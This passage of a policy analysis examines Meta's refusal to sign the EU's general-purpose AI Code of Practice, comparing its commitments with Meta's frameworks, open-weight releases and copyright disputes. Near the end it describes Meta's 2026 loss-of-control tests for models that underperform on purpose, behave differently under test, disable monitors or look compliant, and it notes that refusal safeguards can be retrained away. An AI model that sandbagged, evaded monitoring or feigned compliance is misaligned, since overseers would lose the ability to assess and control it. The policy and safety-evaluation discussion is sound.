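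Meta's framework had no incident procedure, and Meta didn't promise to tell a regulator or anyone else about a particular incident. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 10% for incident escalation procedures. They gave 0% to Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which both later signed the Code.

### Records and what the public sees

Under Commitment 10, a signatory must keep detailed descriptions of its models, evaluations and safeguards in case the AI Office requests them. It must also record its key decisions and why it chose particular methods, so it can show it followed the Code. Meta said its risk assessments document mitigation strategies and remaining risks, so it already had some of these records. But it didn't say how long it kept them or promise to show them to anyone outside the company.

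The public would have learned much less than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on public scrutiny. Meta had already published its framework in full, which was more than the Code required. The main addition would have been a summary of its risk assessment results for each new model that was riskier than its predecessors.

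### All ten commitments compared

Some commitments would have required Meta to do new safety work, while others would mainly have required it to show a regulator work it had already done. The table sorts the commitments by main effect, based on Meta's written promises.

| Commitment | Meta's framework of February 2025 | Main additions from signing | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Thresholds and a process for applying them | Test schedule, forecasts, yearly reviews and a changelog | New work |
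| 2. Identifying risks | Cyberattacks, scams, and chemical and biological weapons | Loss of control, harmful manipulation and a wider search for other risks | New work |
| 3. Analysing risks | Threat modelling and realistic tests | Standards for tests, estimates of likelihood and independent evaluators | New work |
| 4. Accepting risks | Rules for stopping development and withholding models | Measurable capability tiers, safety margins and withdrawal after release | New work |
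| 5. Safety mitigations | Examples of techniques | Safeguards robust enough to withstand attack | New work |
| 6. Security | Restricted access, with a cost limit at the critical level | A goal that names the attackers, and 25 objectives | New work |
| 7. Model Reports | Model cards and research papers | A full report to the AI Office for each model, with updates | Disclosure |
| 8. Responsibility | A leadership team with no named posts | Defined roles, independent monitoring, resources and a healthy risk culture | New work |
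| 9. Serious incidents | No procedure | Tracking, and first reports within 2 to 15 days | Disclosure |
| 10. Records and summaries | Published framework and internal risk assessments | Records for at least ten years and some public summaries | Disclosure |

Seven commitments involve mainly new safety work, and three belong to the other group. The division isn't exact, because Commitment 1 also requires the company to send its framework to the AI Office, and Commitment 9 requires it to investigate incidents as well as report them. Commitment 8 is mostly about organisation, but without it new safety work would still account for six commitments.

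Signing might have required less new work in practice. Meta's model card for Llama 4 shows that the company ran tests without publishing the results, and it may have had security measures and internal controls that it left out of its framework. If Meta was already doing much of what the Code required, signing would mainly have meant showing that work to the AI Office.

Some of the new work would probably have affected Meta's models everywhere. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions, given the cost, so a model that Meta tested and secured for the EU would usually be the one it released elsewhere. But the one-year grace period for signatories meant Meta wouldn't have needed everything in place when it signed.

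## Whether the Code went beyond the AI Act

Kaplan said the Code's measures went far beyond the AI Act. Signing would have given Meta a good deal of new work, but that does not prove his claim, because the Act may already have required the work. If he was right, Meta could have refused on principle while still intending to meet its duties under Article 55. He never compared the two texts in public, so the detailed argument comes from other people.

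### The case for overreach

In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argued that the Code's third draft went beyond the AI Act. He said a code of practice exists to clarify duties that legislators have already imposed, but the drafters were adding new ones. His main example was the requirement to have outsiders assess a model's systemic risks before release, whereas the Act requires only adversarial testing. Ebers objected that such measures would bypass the democratic process, though he didn't claim that they were unreasonable.

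He also argued that if the Code contained new duties, the Commission would exceed its powers by approving it. He expected the Commission to approve the Code through an implementing act, a decision that puts a law into effect. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that such an act may not amend or supplement the law itself.

Trade associations put more weight on the burden of compliance. On the day the final text appeared, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said the Code still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions on General-Purpose AI Models Nears* (2025). CCIA had already warned in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, that overreach in the third draft could put signatories at a disadvantage.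 A company that believed this had a commercial as well as a legal reason not to sign, since signing would commit it to work that a competitor outside the Code could avoid.

Ebers's constitutional argument no longer applies because the Commission didn't adopt the implementing act it was directed at. The experts also met part of his other objection by limiting the outside assessment to model evaluations. But he also argued that the Code would shape how the Commission interprets the Act, whatever the Code's formal status. Skadden's *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025) makes the same prediction about the final text. That part of his case still stands, so it matters whether the final Code contains duties that the Act doesn't.

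### Detail that the Act invites

A code can be far more detailed than Article 55 without exceeding it. In *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, the legislators want codes to cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the types of systemic risk and the procedures for assessing and managing them. In the European Commission's *Recital 116*, they add that codes should help establish a taxonomy of risks and focus on specific measures. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they don't create duties by themselves.)

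A fair way to test whether a measure goes beyond the AI Act is to ask if a company could leave it out and still do everything Article 55 requires. If it couldn't, the measure only spells out a duty the Act already imposes. The table applies this test to the provisions most open to the criticism that they go further.

| Provision of the Code | Closest wording in the Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation, with two exemptions | State-of-the-art evaluation (Article 55); "internal or independent external testing" (recital 114) | Adds a duty |
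| Four risks that every signatory must assess | "Possible systemic risks at Union level" (Article 55), with examples in recital 110 | Specifies a duty |
| Framework and Model Report for the AI Office around release | Incident reports (Article 55); documentation on request (Article 53); reports by participants in a code (Article 56) | Adds to Article 55, but has a basis in Article 56 |
| Forecasts of future capability | Notice that a model will cross the computing threshold (Article 52) | Adds a duty |
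| Interpretation according to the Code's purpose | None, though EU courts read legislation this way | Adds no separate duty |

### Outside evaluators

The wording of the Act largely supports critics of this requirement. The European Commission's *Recital 114* provides for adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". This most naturally means that a provider may use its own staff if that is appropriate. The Code requires it to use outsiders as well unless one of the two exemptions applies. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out this mismatch in the first draft, so the experts had months to remove the requirement and chose to keep a version of it.

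Supporters can argue that "as appropriate" also means that internal testing is sometimes not enough. A developer has an interest in finding its own model safe, and a mistake would matter most with the most capable models. Supporters can also point to the words "state of the art" in Article 55, since several leading developers already use outside testers. But those words describe the protocols and tools for testing, not the people who carry it out.

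The structure of the Act also supports the critics. For some high-risk AI systems, the legislators expressly required certification by an outside organisation, known as a notified body. They wrote nothing similar into Article 55, although they gave the Commission its own power to evaluate models. A provider that tested its models rigorously with its own staff could therefore reasonably argue that it had complied with the article. The Code adds a duty here, which is the best single example supporting Kaplan's claim.

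This addition is limited, however, because the provider still chooses the evaluators and decides whether to release the model. It can also go ahead without an outside evaluation if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified.

### The four risks

The Code's fixed list of risks is much easier to defend. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The Code's fourth risk, harmful manipulation, has a looser basis in the same recital, which covers disinformation and harm to democratic processes but does not name manipulation.

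A company could object that the Act defines a systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, and that its model might not pose all four risks on the Code's list. But it would have to examine the model to know that. Under the Code, signatories should also interpret the list in line with the Act's definition when in doubt.

The drafters left out some of what the recital would have supported. The recital gives discrimination as an example, but it isn't one of the four risks that every signatory must analyse. Several members of the European Parliament complained that the Code was too weak. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Axel Voss wrote for the group that the Code narrowed the Act's scope and created legal uncertainty. The members objected to late cuts to public transparency and to weaker provisions on assessing and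 mitigating risk.

Meta's 2025 framework omitted loss of control, but the company would gain little on this point by staying outside the Code. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess "possible systemic risks", and the legislators named problems of control as an example. A non-signatory that ignored them would struggle to show that it had complied.

### Reports and forecasts

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report only serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 53 also requires them to hand over technical documentation, including test results, on request. Signatories of the Code must finalise their safety framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. They must also send the framework and the Model Report to the AI Office without being asked.

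The Code's reporting commitments go further than Article 55, but they have a basis in Article 56(5), under which the AI Office is to aim for participants in a code to report regularly on how they carry out their commitments. The European Commission text cites that paragraph as a legal basis for both the framework and the Model Report. A company therefore accepts reporting when it joins a code, and a non-signatory doesn't owe the same reports. Kaplan couldn't fairly say that the Code went outside the AI Act here, only that it asked for more than Article 55.

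The forecasts have less support in the Act. *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the closest duty, which is to notify the Commission about the computing threshold. That duty concerns one model and a quantity the company controls, whereas the Code requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier, possibly one it hasn't started to train. Article 55 covers risks from developing a model, but it's hard to read that as a duty to predict the next one. The burden of forecasting is small, since a signatory may give a wide range of dates.

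Another, less discussed addition is in Commitment 4, which allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Code cites only Article 55(1) for this rule, and that article does not explicitly require providers to stop. Meta could not easily object, because it had already promised in its own framework to stop development at its critical threshold.

Most of the remaining commitments stay close to the Act. Recital 114 mentions accountability and governance processes, monitoring after release, and measures throughout a model's life. Recital 115 mentions securing model weights and controlling access to them. The Code therefore makes only a few additions to the Act, and describing them as "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" is an exaggeration.

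### Which choice leaves a provider less certain

Kaplan also complained of legal uncertainties for model developers. The best evidence for his complaint is the Code's rule on interpretation. Signatories accept that every commitment should be read in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and that reading it this way is particularly important because AI develops so fast. A company could therefore follow the text closely and later learn that the AI Office had expected more.

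The phrase "state of the art" adds to the problem. The Code's glossary defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Article 55 of the Act applies the phrase only to evaluation protocols and tools, but the Code also requires signatories to have a state-of-the-art safety framework and to use state-of-the-art methods to model and estimate risk. Signatories therefore have to meet a standard that rises as the field improves. A lawyer advising Meta could reasonably have marked these passages as risks.

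Staying out of the Code doesn't remove the risk, because EU courts interpret legislation by its purpose too, and Article 55 has far less text to limit how they read it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article published after the second draft, finds that ambiguities in the legal provisions give the AI Office substantial discretion in applying them. A company that hasn't signed has fewer agreed details to rely on when the AI Office uses that discretion.

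If someone steals a model's parameters, a signatory has five days from learning of its model's involvement to send a first report, while a non-signatory has to decide what "without undue delay" means. The Code also suggests that signatories allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A non-signatory can choose a shorter period, but it won't know whether the Commission accepts that choice until it is assessed.

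During the one-year grace period, the AI Office also wouldn't reproach signatories for violating the Act if they fell short of the Code, according to a Commission statement quoted by Gil Gasiola. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports a warning from lawyers at William Fry that this created a two-tier system and exposed non-signatories to immediate legal risk. The risk of fines wasn't immediate, because the Commission couldn't impose any until August 2026, but the lawyers were right that non-signatories had less certainty than signatories.

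Signing the Code doesn't make a company completely certain of its legal position, because adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, but a signatory has a much better idea of what the regulator expects. By refusing, Meta gained freedom to choose its methods but gave up some certainty about whether they would be enough. That can be a sensible choice, but a company that makes it isn't mainly looking for legal certainty.

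Some of the uncertainty in July 2025 came from outside the Code. For example, two days before Meta's refusal, Gil Gasiola noted that the Commission still needed to publish its template for the training summary, which Meta had to provide whether or not it signed the Code.

### Voluntary and approved

The simplest reply to the charge of overreach is that the Code is voluntary, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes it. In the strict legal sense, then, it couldn't extend Meta's obligations.

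This reply is less convincing about the Code's practical effects. The French law firm UGGC Avocats noted that the Commission had already announced stricter controls for non-signatories. If the AI Office compares every provider's measures with the Code, a company may hire outside evaluators just to avoid a dispute. As more developers do so, it becomes easier to describe outside evaluation as the state of the art under Article 55. A voluntary addition could then become part of how the Commission interprets the law.

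Whether the Code goes beyond the AI Act depends on how the Commission uses it. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the safety chapter as a set of concrete state-of-the-art practices that providers can rely on. Practices that are meant to be enough for compliance can exceed the legal minimum without raising it. CSET, by contrast, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice. If the AI Office took that view and treated outside evaluation as compulsory for everyone, Meta's objection would be much stronger.

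Supporters can also point to the Code's official approval on 1 August 2025, two weeks after Meta's refusal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

Under Article 56, the Commission and the member states assessed whether the Code covered the duties in the Act. A code that demanded much more than the law could pass that test. Their approval shows that they considered the Code sufficient, but it doesn't refute the claim that parts of it were excessive.

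### Copyright and the lawsuits against Meta

Meta may have had a stronger reason to avoid the copyright chapter, because it was defending lawsuits over its training data. In Kadrey v. Meta, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued the company in California for using pirated copies of their books to train Llama. On 25 June 2025, about three weeks before the refusal, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence before him. He stressed that the authors had made the wrong arguments and that he wasn't declaring Meta's use of copyrighted material lawful in general. A claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them through a file-sharing network was still undecided.

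Fair use is an American doctrine, so the ruling gave Meta little protection in Europe. French publishers' and authors' associations had sued Meta in Paris in March 2025, also over training on books.

Some of the Code's copyright commitments were awkward against this background. According to Gil Gasiola, signatories may collect only lawfully accessible works, may not circumvent technical protections, and must exclude websites on a list EU authorities will draw up. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, use technical measures against infringing outputs, and give rights holders a way to complain. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* advised companies that scrape data to consider these rules carefully, because they include some of the Code's clearest obligations and could become a focus of enforcement.

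Part of the copyright chapter can also be criticised for going beyond the Act, which requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. Ebers argued that two measures in the third draft went further. One required developers to make reasonable efforts to check whether a crawler that respected opt-outs had collected protected content, and the other required them to take steps against infringing outputs from products built on the model. The experts dropped the first measure from the final text but kept a duty to limit infringing outputs. Copyright law may already give developers reason to limit such outputs, but the Act's short provision on copyright policy does not clearly require them to design technical safeguards.

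Still, refusing the copyright chapter gave Meta only limited protection. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's measures don't affect compliance with copyright law, so signing would not have excused past copying or amounted to an admission of it. Even without signing, Meta must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, and that summary may be more useful to people suing the company than a promise about future crawling.

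The timing makes copyright a plausible motive, but the evidence is circumstantial. Kaplan didn't mention copyright in his post, and Google and Microsoft signed the copyright chapter after lobbying against the measures in its drafts.

### Why xAI's choice matters

Companies could sign individual chapters of the Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. If Meta had objected only to the Copyright chapter, it could have signed the other two. It could likewise have left out only the Safety and Security chapter if its objection was to outside evaluation or forecasting. Since Meta rejected all three chapters, an objection to only one can't fully explain its decision.

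On 16 July, Gil Gasiola wrote that it was unclear whether the Commission would accept partial signatures. The Act seemed to allow only providers without systemic-risk models to limit themselves to the commitments on transparency and copyright. Meta may therefore have thought on 18 July that it had to sign the whole Code or none of it. But the Commission accepted xAI's partial signature, and Meta still hadn't signed any chapter by September 2026.

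Meta could also have had a tactical reason to reject the whole Code over copyright. Signing everything except the copyright chapter would have drawn attention to the issue while authors and publishers were suing Meta. A company that signs only part of the Code also gets no benefits for the duties it leaves out. So copyright may have contributed to the decision, but it doesn't explain why Meta gave up the advantages of the other chapters.

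The Transparency chapter gives the least support to the claim that the Code went beyond the Act. It mainly lists the information the Act requires providers to document and supplies a form for it. According to Gil Gasiola, it also restates limits that protect companies. National authorities must request information through the AI Office, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the information must be strictly necessary for the authority's work. A company worried about regulators exceeding their powers had good reason to welcome these limits.

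A principled legal objection could still cover the whole Code if it concerned how the Code was drafted rather than what it contains. Ebers came close to this position when he argued that a drafting process without proper procedural rules shouldn't define what the law requires. Someone who held that view could consistently refuse even a harmless chapter. Kaplan didn't make that argument in his post. He objected to the Code's contents without identifying specific measures.

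## Whether the refusal protected the open release of models

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their best models closed. It may therefore have expected the Safety and Security chapter to burden it more than them, because a developer can't supervise or take back a model that other people have downloaded. On this reading, Meta refused to sign so that it could keep releasing models openly. Kaplan had complained in February 2025 about hurdles for Western open-source models, though he didn't repeat the complaint in July.

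### What gets harder once the weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, notice when someone is trying to write malware, and close that person's account. Meta gives up this ability when it publishes a model's weights. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the company can't see the inputs or outputs of a Llama model that someone else is running, unless the user sends them to Meta or publishes them.

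A signatory must still monitor its models after release. The European Commission text lists eleven example methods, which a signatory only has to take into account. Logging inputs and outputs is the least useful of these for an open-weight model, but most of the others would work, including bug bounties, public leaderboards and searches of software repositories. Meta could also have asked the cloud companies that host Llama to pass on signs of misuse. But a criminal group that runs the model on its own machines might leave no trace until it attacks someone.

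Withdrawing an open-weight model is harder still. Meta can delete its own download page, ask other sites to do the same and change the licence for later users. Under the Code, changing the licence counts as a way to restrict a model, but it doesn't stop people who already have copies and ignore licences. A developer of open models therefore has to get the decision right before publication. The required safety margin makes this harder, because anyone can make an open model more capable after its release.

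Commitment 5 requires safeguards that withstand retraining, which are also harder to build for an open model. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the knowledge, and someone with the weights can retrain it on examples of helpful answers until it stops refusing.

A signatory could deal with this by removing dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less knowledge to recover. It could also retrain the model as an attacker would and show that the result still isn't dangerous enough to matter. If it is, the company probably has to keep the weights closed.

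Meta's own framework also barred the release of high-risk models, so it would conflict with the Code mainly over a dangerous model that added little to what was already available. Meta could publish the weights of such a model under its framework, but a signatory to the Code would find publication much harder to justify.

### What the chapter allows for published weights

The experts made some allowances for open models, mostly in the security rules. Commitment 6 stops applying once a company publishes a model's weights, and it exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

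The exemption helps companies that are catching up more than the leader in open models. A model that only equals the best downloadable one doesn't qualify, and the comparison is between single versions of each model. Meta might still have benefited. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta claims the lead only among American models. If a Chinese open-weight model was better, a signatory in Meta's position would not have had to meet Commitment 6 for this model, even before publishing it.

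The monitoring provisions contain smaller allowances. One example method, which covers features outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning, refers to models whose weights aren't public. Publishing the weights also counts as giving outside evaluators access. But if Meta had an internal version trained to answer everything, publishing only the safer one might not be enough.

Open-weight models are not exempt from monitoring itself, withdrawal or the need for robust safeguards. The wording is flexible, since monitoring must be "appropriate" and a company withdraws a model "as necessary". But a company deciding whether to sign in 2025 couldn't know how the AI Office would apply those words to a model the company could no longer control. This is a reasonable ground for concern, and the best argument for this reading in the chapter's text.

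The chapter doesn't try to prevent open release, though. Its examples of safeguards include staging access by "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially", which implies that a company may publish them later. Meta did much the same in 2026, when it had Muse Spark 1.2 on the market as a closed product by 10 August and released the weights of Muse Spark Open, apparently a version of that model, on 15 October.

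Refusing to sign also gave Meta's open models limited protection. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk cover open models whether or not their provider signs the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission's enforcement powers include model recalls. Those powers also apply to companies that haven't signed. Meta could argue for lighter monitoring than the Code's, but it still couldn't control weights it had already published.

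### Which of Meta's models the chapter would have covered

Whether the chapter covered a model depended mainly on the 10^25 threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust its parameters. The Llama 4 models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parameters are active for any one token, so the calculation counts only the active ones.

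Meta has published the inputs for its main Llama models. It reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in its Llama 3 paper, and it gave the figures for Scout and Maverick in its Llama 4 model card. Behemoth is a much larger Llama 4 model that Meta previewed in April 2025 but had not released when it refused to sign. Meta gave Behemoth's number of active parameters and said that the Llama 4 training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. The estimate for Behemoth assumes that Meta would train it on 30 trillion.

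| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? | Status in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Weights public since July 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | About 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | No | Weights public since April 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | About 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | Weights public since April 2025 |
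| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 5.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Unreleased |

These results don't depend much on the exact inputs. Maverick would need more than four times its estimated compute to reach the threshold, and fine-tuning is unlikely to add that much. Behemoth would cross it after about 5.8 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the assumed amount. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*, Meta described Behemoth as a teacher for its new models, but a teacher's training compute doesn't count towards the smaller model's total.

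The presumption therefore did not apply to Maverick and Scout, though the Commission could still have designated them. Llama 3.1 405B was the only model in the table that was both above the threshold and already public. Because Meta had released it in July 2024, before the cutoff of 2 August 2025, the company had until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, by which time the model would be three years old. It might have been useful to Meta as a safe reference for later models of similar ability.

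Signing in July 2025 would have put very little immediate pressure on Meta's existing open releases. Behemoth was the exception, if Meta still planned to release it in the EU. It would have counted as a new model, and Meta would have had to notify the Commission about it whether or not Meta signed. Signing would also have required Meta to finalise a safety framework that met the Code's standard within four weeks of notifying. This would have been a real burden, but the AI Office had promised signatories leniency in the first year.

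Meta may have been thinking about later models instead. If it had signed, the code would have covered any large model it released openly in 2026 or 2027, and Meta had reason to plan for those releases if it expected each generation to be more capable. The refusal can more plausibly be explained as a wish to keep the option of releasing future models openly than as a defence of anything Meta had already published.

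It isn't clear which open models the chapter would have covered, even for 2026. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, so it would reach 10^25 operations after about 40 trillion training tokens. Meta hasn't published a token count for it. The closest evidence is Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, which reports more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio, in data collected up to June 2026.

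If Meta trained Muse Spark Open on the same data, the minimum of 30 trillion tokens would give about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. But that figure is a lower bound and leaves out any compute Meta used for later training, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

### Llama's licence terms in the EU

Meta began restricting open access to its models in Europe before the Code had a first draft. In July 2024, it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model (one that handles images or other media as well as text) in the EU. RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

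Meta wrote this restriction into the usage policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to multimodal models from people who live in the EU and companies whose main place of business is there. This covered both of the Llama 4 models Meta had released, Scout and Maverick, because both are multimodal. A company based in Lyon could not legally download Maverick and build on it, though a competitor in Boston could.

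The models can still reach Europe despite the restriction. European consumers may use products that contain them, and Meta allows companies based elsewhere to sell such products in the EU. An American company may even have staff in its Paris office work on the model. This makes it difficult to argue that Meta had clearly excluded the models from the EU market and so was not their provider there. The restriction hurt European developers, who would normally benefit most from an open release.

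Meta was already restricting European companies' use of its newest models, a choice it made before anyone had drafted the Code. This weakens Kaplan's claim that the Code would hold back European companies that build on frontier models. The restriction shows that Meta took European regulation seriously enough to give up some open distribution because of it. But it also shows that Meta could keep publishing weights for the rest of the world while limiting their use in Europe, so it had another way to protect its open releases if European rules became too demanding.

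The licence also doesn't qualify as open source under the AI Act. Meta excludes Europeans from some models and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, a condition the Commission doesn't accept. Meta calls the terms "a bespoke commercial license". In a forum discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one participant objected that Europeans were excluded and told Meta to stop calling Llama 4 open source.

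Meta could have obtained some relief without any change to the Code by releasing its models under a genuinely open licence. Those below the systemic-risk threshold could then have qualified for the open-source exemption.

### Signatories that also publish weights

Mistral AI and OpenAI are both on the European Commission's list of signatories, and both publish weights.

Mistral is the better comparison because open models are central to its business. Since signing, it has released Large 4, which TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* describes as a trillion-parameter model meant to challenge Chinese companies in the open-weight market. Large 4's training compute is uncertain because the total number of parameters doesn't show how many are active. But Mistral was evidently willing to accept the chapter for any model that crosses the threshold,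 and it kept building large open models. As a French company, it had more to gain than Meta from good relations with the Commission, so its decision is an imperfect guide to what Meta could have accepted.

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before releasing them, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below the level its own policy treats as high risk. A developer can therefore test how a model behaves without its safeguards before deciding whether to publish it, which is much of what the Code asks of open releases.

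However, the larger model uses only about 5 billion parameters per token and was almost certainly trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. OpenAI kept its most capable models closed, so its signature shows that a company can accept the Code and publish smaller models, but not whether a company that wants to publish its best model could comfortably sign.

### Meta's turn towards closed models

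In 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future", according to Fortune. He argued that openness spreads the benefits of AI and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Fortune notes that by 2025 Meta had been more willing than most large technology companies to open its frontier models, although many people disputed whether Llama's licence was open source. On its own, this record makes it easy to believe that Meta was defending open release.

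Meta weakened its commitment to open release within two weeks of refusing to sign. In a letter about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Zuckerberg warned that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). He cited safety, not the Code, as the reason. If Meta had given up the benefits of signing to protect open release, it would have had little reason to qualify that commitment so soon, unless it wanted to remain free to keep some models closed.

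Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta introduced it in April 2026 as the first product of its new Superintelligence Labs, and *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as a turn away from the open-weight strategy. Meta could monitor the closed model and switch it off, so the difficulties specific to open release no longer applied to its best system.

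Meta partly reversed course in August 2026. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed for laptops. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta used the Apache 2.0 licence, which sets no user limit and doesn't exclude Europeans. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that he also called for the removal of hurdles facing American open models. He was appealing to the US government, and he was most concerned about competition from China.

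Glimmer is good evidence that Meta still valued open release, but weak evidence that refusing to sign the Code protected it. Meta trained the model partly on the outputs of Muse Spark. Even if all 30 billion parameters are active, training would need more than 55 trillion tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* reports that Meta placed the model outside its own framework's definition of frontier AI. The Safety and Security chapter would therefore probably not have applied, and Meta could have signed the Code and released Glimmer in the same way.

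Muse Spark Open is more relevant because it is much larger and might be above the threshold. Meta gave it extra safety training because anyone can modify an open model, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*. This at least attempts what Commitment 5 requires, though Meta's statement doesn't show that the safety training would survive retraining by someone determined to remove it.

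Meta did not go back to routinely opening its best models. It promised to resume releasing "some" open models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights. Muse Wonder, which is more advanced than Muse Spark Open, also stayed closed. According to TechCentral.ie, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

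This is close to the policy OpenAI adopted as a signatory, which keeps its best models closed and releases smaller or older ones openly. Meta's open releases may still be larger than OpenAI's, and the Safety and Security chapter could add work for some of them. But wanting to publish weights can't explain why Meta also stayed out of the Transparency and Copyright chapters, which don't require a company to monitor or withdraw a model. Meta also didn't sign once its leading model was closed. In the July 2026 version of its training summary for Muse Spark, it still answered "No" when asked whether it was a signatory.

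## Meta's revised framework of April 2026 and the question of unwillingness

Meta may not have wanted to do what the Safety and Security chapter requires. Among the company's critics, Nemitz and Oueslati came closest to saying so when they inferred that its position had little to do with the Code's contents. But they described that position as a way to put pressure on the drafters, not as reluctance to test models. Corporate Europe Observatory's source said that developers in general, not Meta in particular, had resisted outside evaluation.

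The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. In 2025, Meta's framework did not cover many of the chapter's duties, its model card for Llama 4 gave no scores for dangerous capabilities, and Kaplan did not name any measure that he thought went too far. But Google signed the Code despite similar gaps in its own documents, even though it warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Code and the AI Act risked slowing AI development in Europe.

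Meta's later conduct is a better test of whether it objected to the safety work itself. On 7 April 2026, almost nine months after refusing to sign the Code, it replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta would have had little reason to take on more safety work voluntarily if it had objected to that work.

### What Meta added

Meta's main test for a dangerous model is now whether it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in it. Under the "uniquely enable" test of 2025, a Meta model could avoid being classed as dangerous if a competitor's model was equally dangerous. This is no longer the case, because several models can each be a material factor.

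Meta also changed what it compares its models with. An outcome now counts as net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". The cyber scenarios likewise compare a model's cost and speed with what would be possible without frontier AI. A rival's release therefore no longer stops an outcome from counting as net new. Parts of the earlier approach remain. The control group in an uplift study still has existing AI models, and "uniquely enable" remains as a second route to the critical level.

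Loss of control joins cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as a third domain. Here Meta doesn't describe a final catastrophe, because many different ones could follow from the same breakdown. It describes two breakdowns instead:

- Meta can no longer judge a model's safety before deployment, because new abilities appear faster than it can test for them or because the model behaves differently under test.
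- Meta can no longer monitor a model in use, because the model disables the monitors or learns to look compliant.

Meta first checks whether a model can complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, underperform on purpose when prompted to, or carry out a second, conflicting task alongside its main one. If it can do any of these, Meta gives it harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer at Meta or evading a monitoring system. Meta also looks for signs that AI research as a whole is speeding up, and would conclude that it is if models in several fields kept saturating new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' release.

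Meta now promises to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, with its risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for deploying the model. It will update the report if, for example, the model is involved in a major incident or Meta decides to publish the weights.

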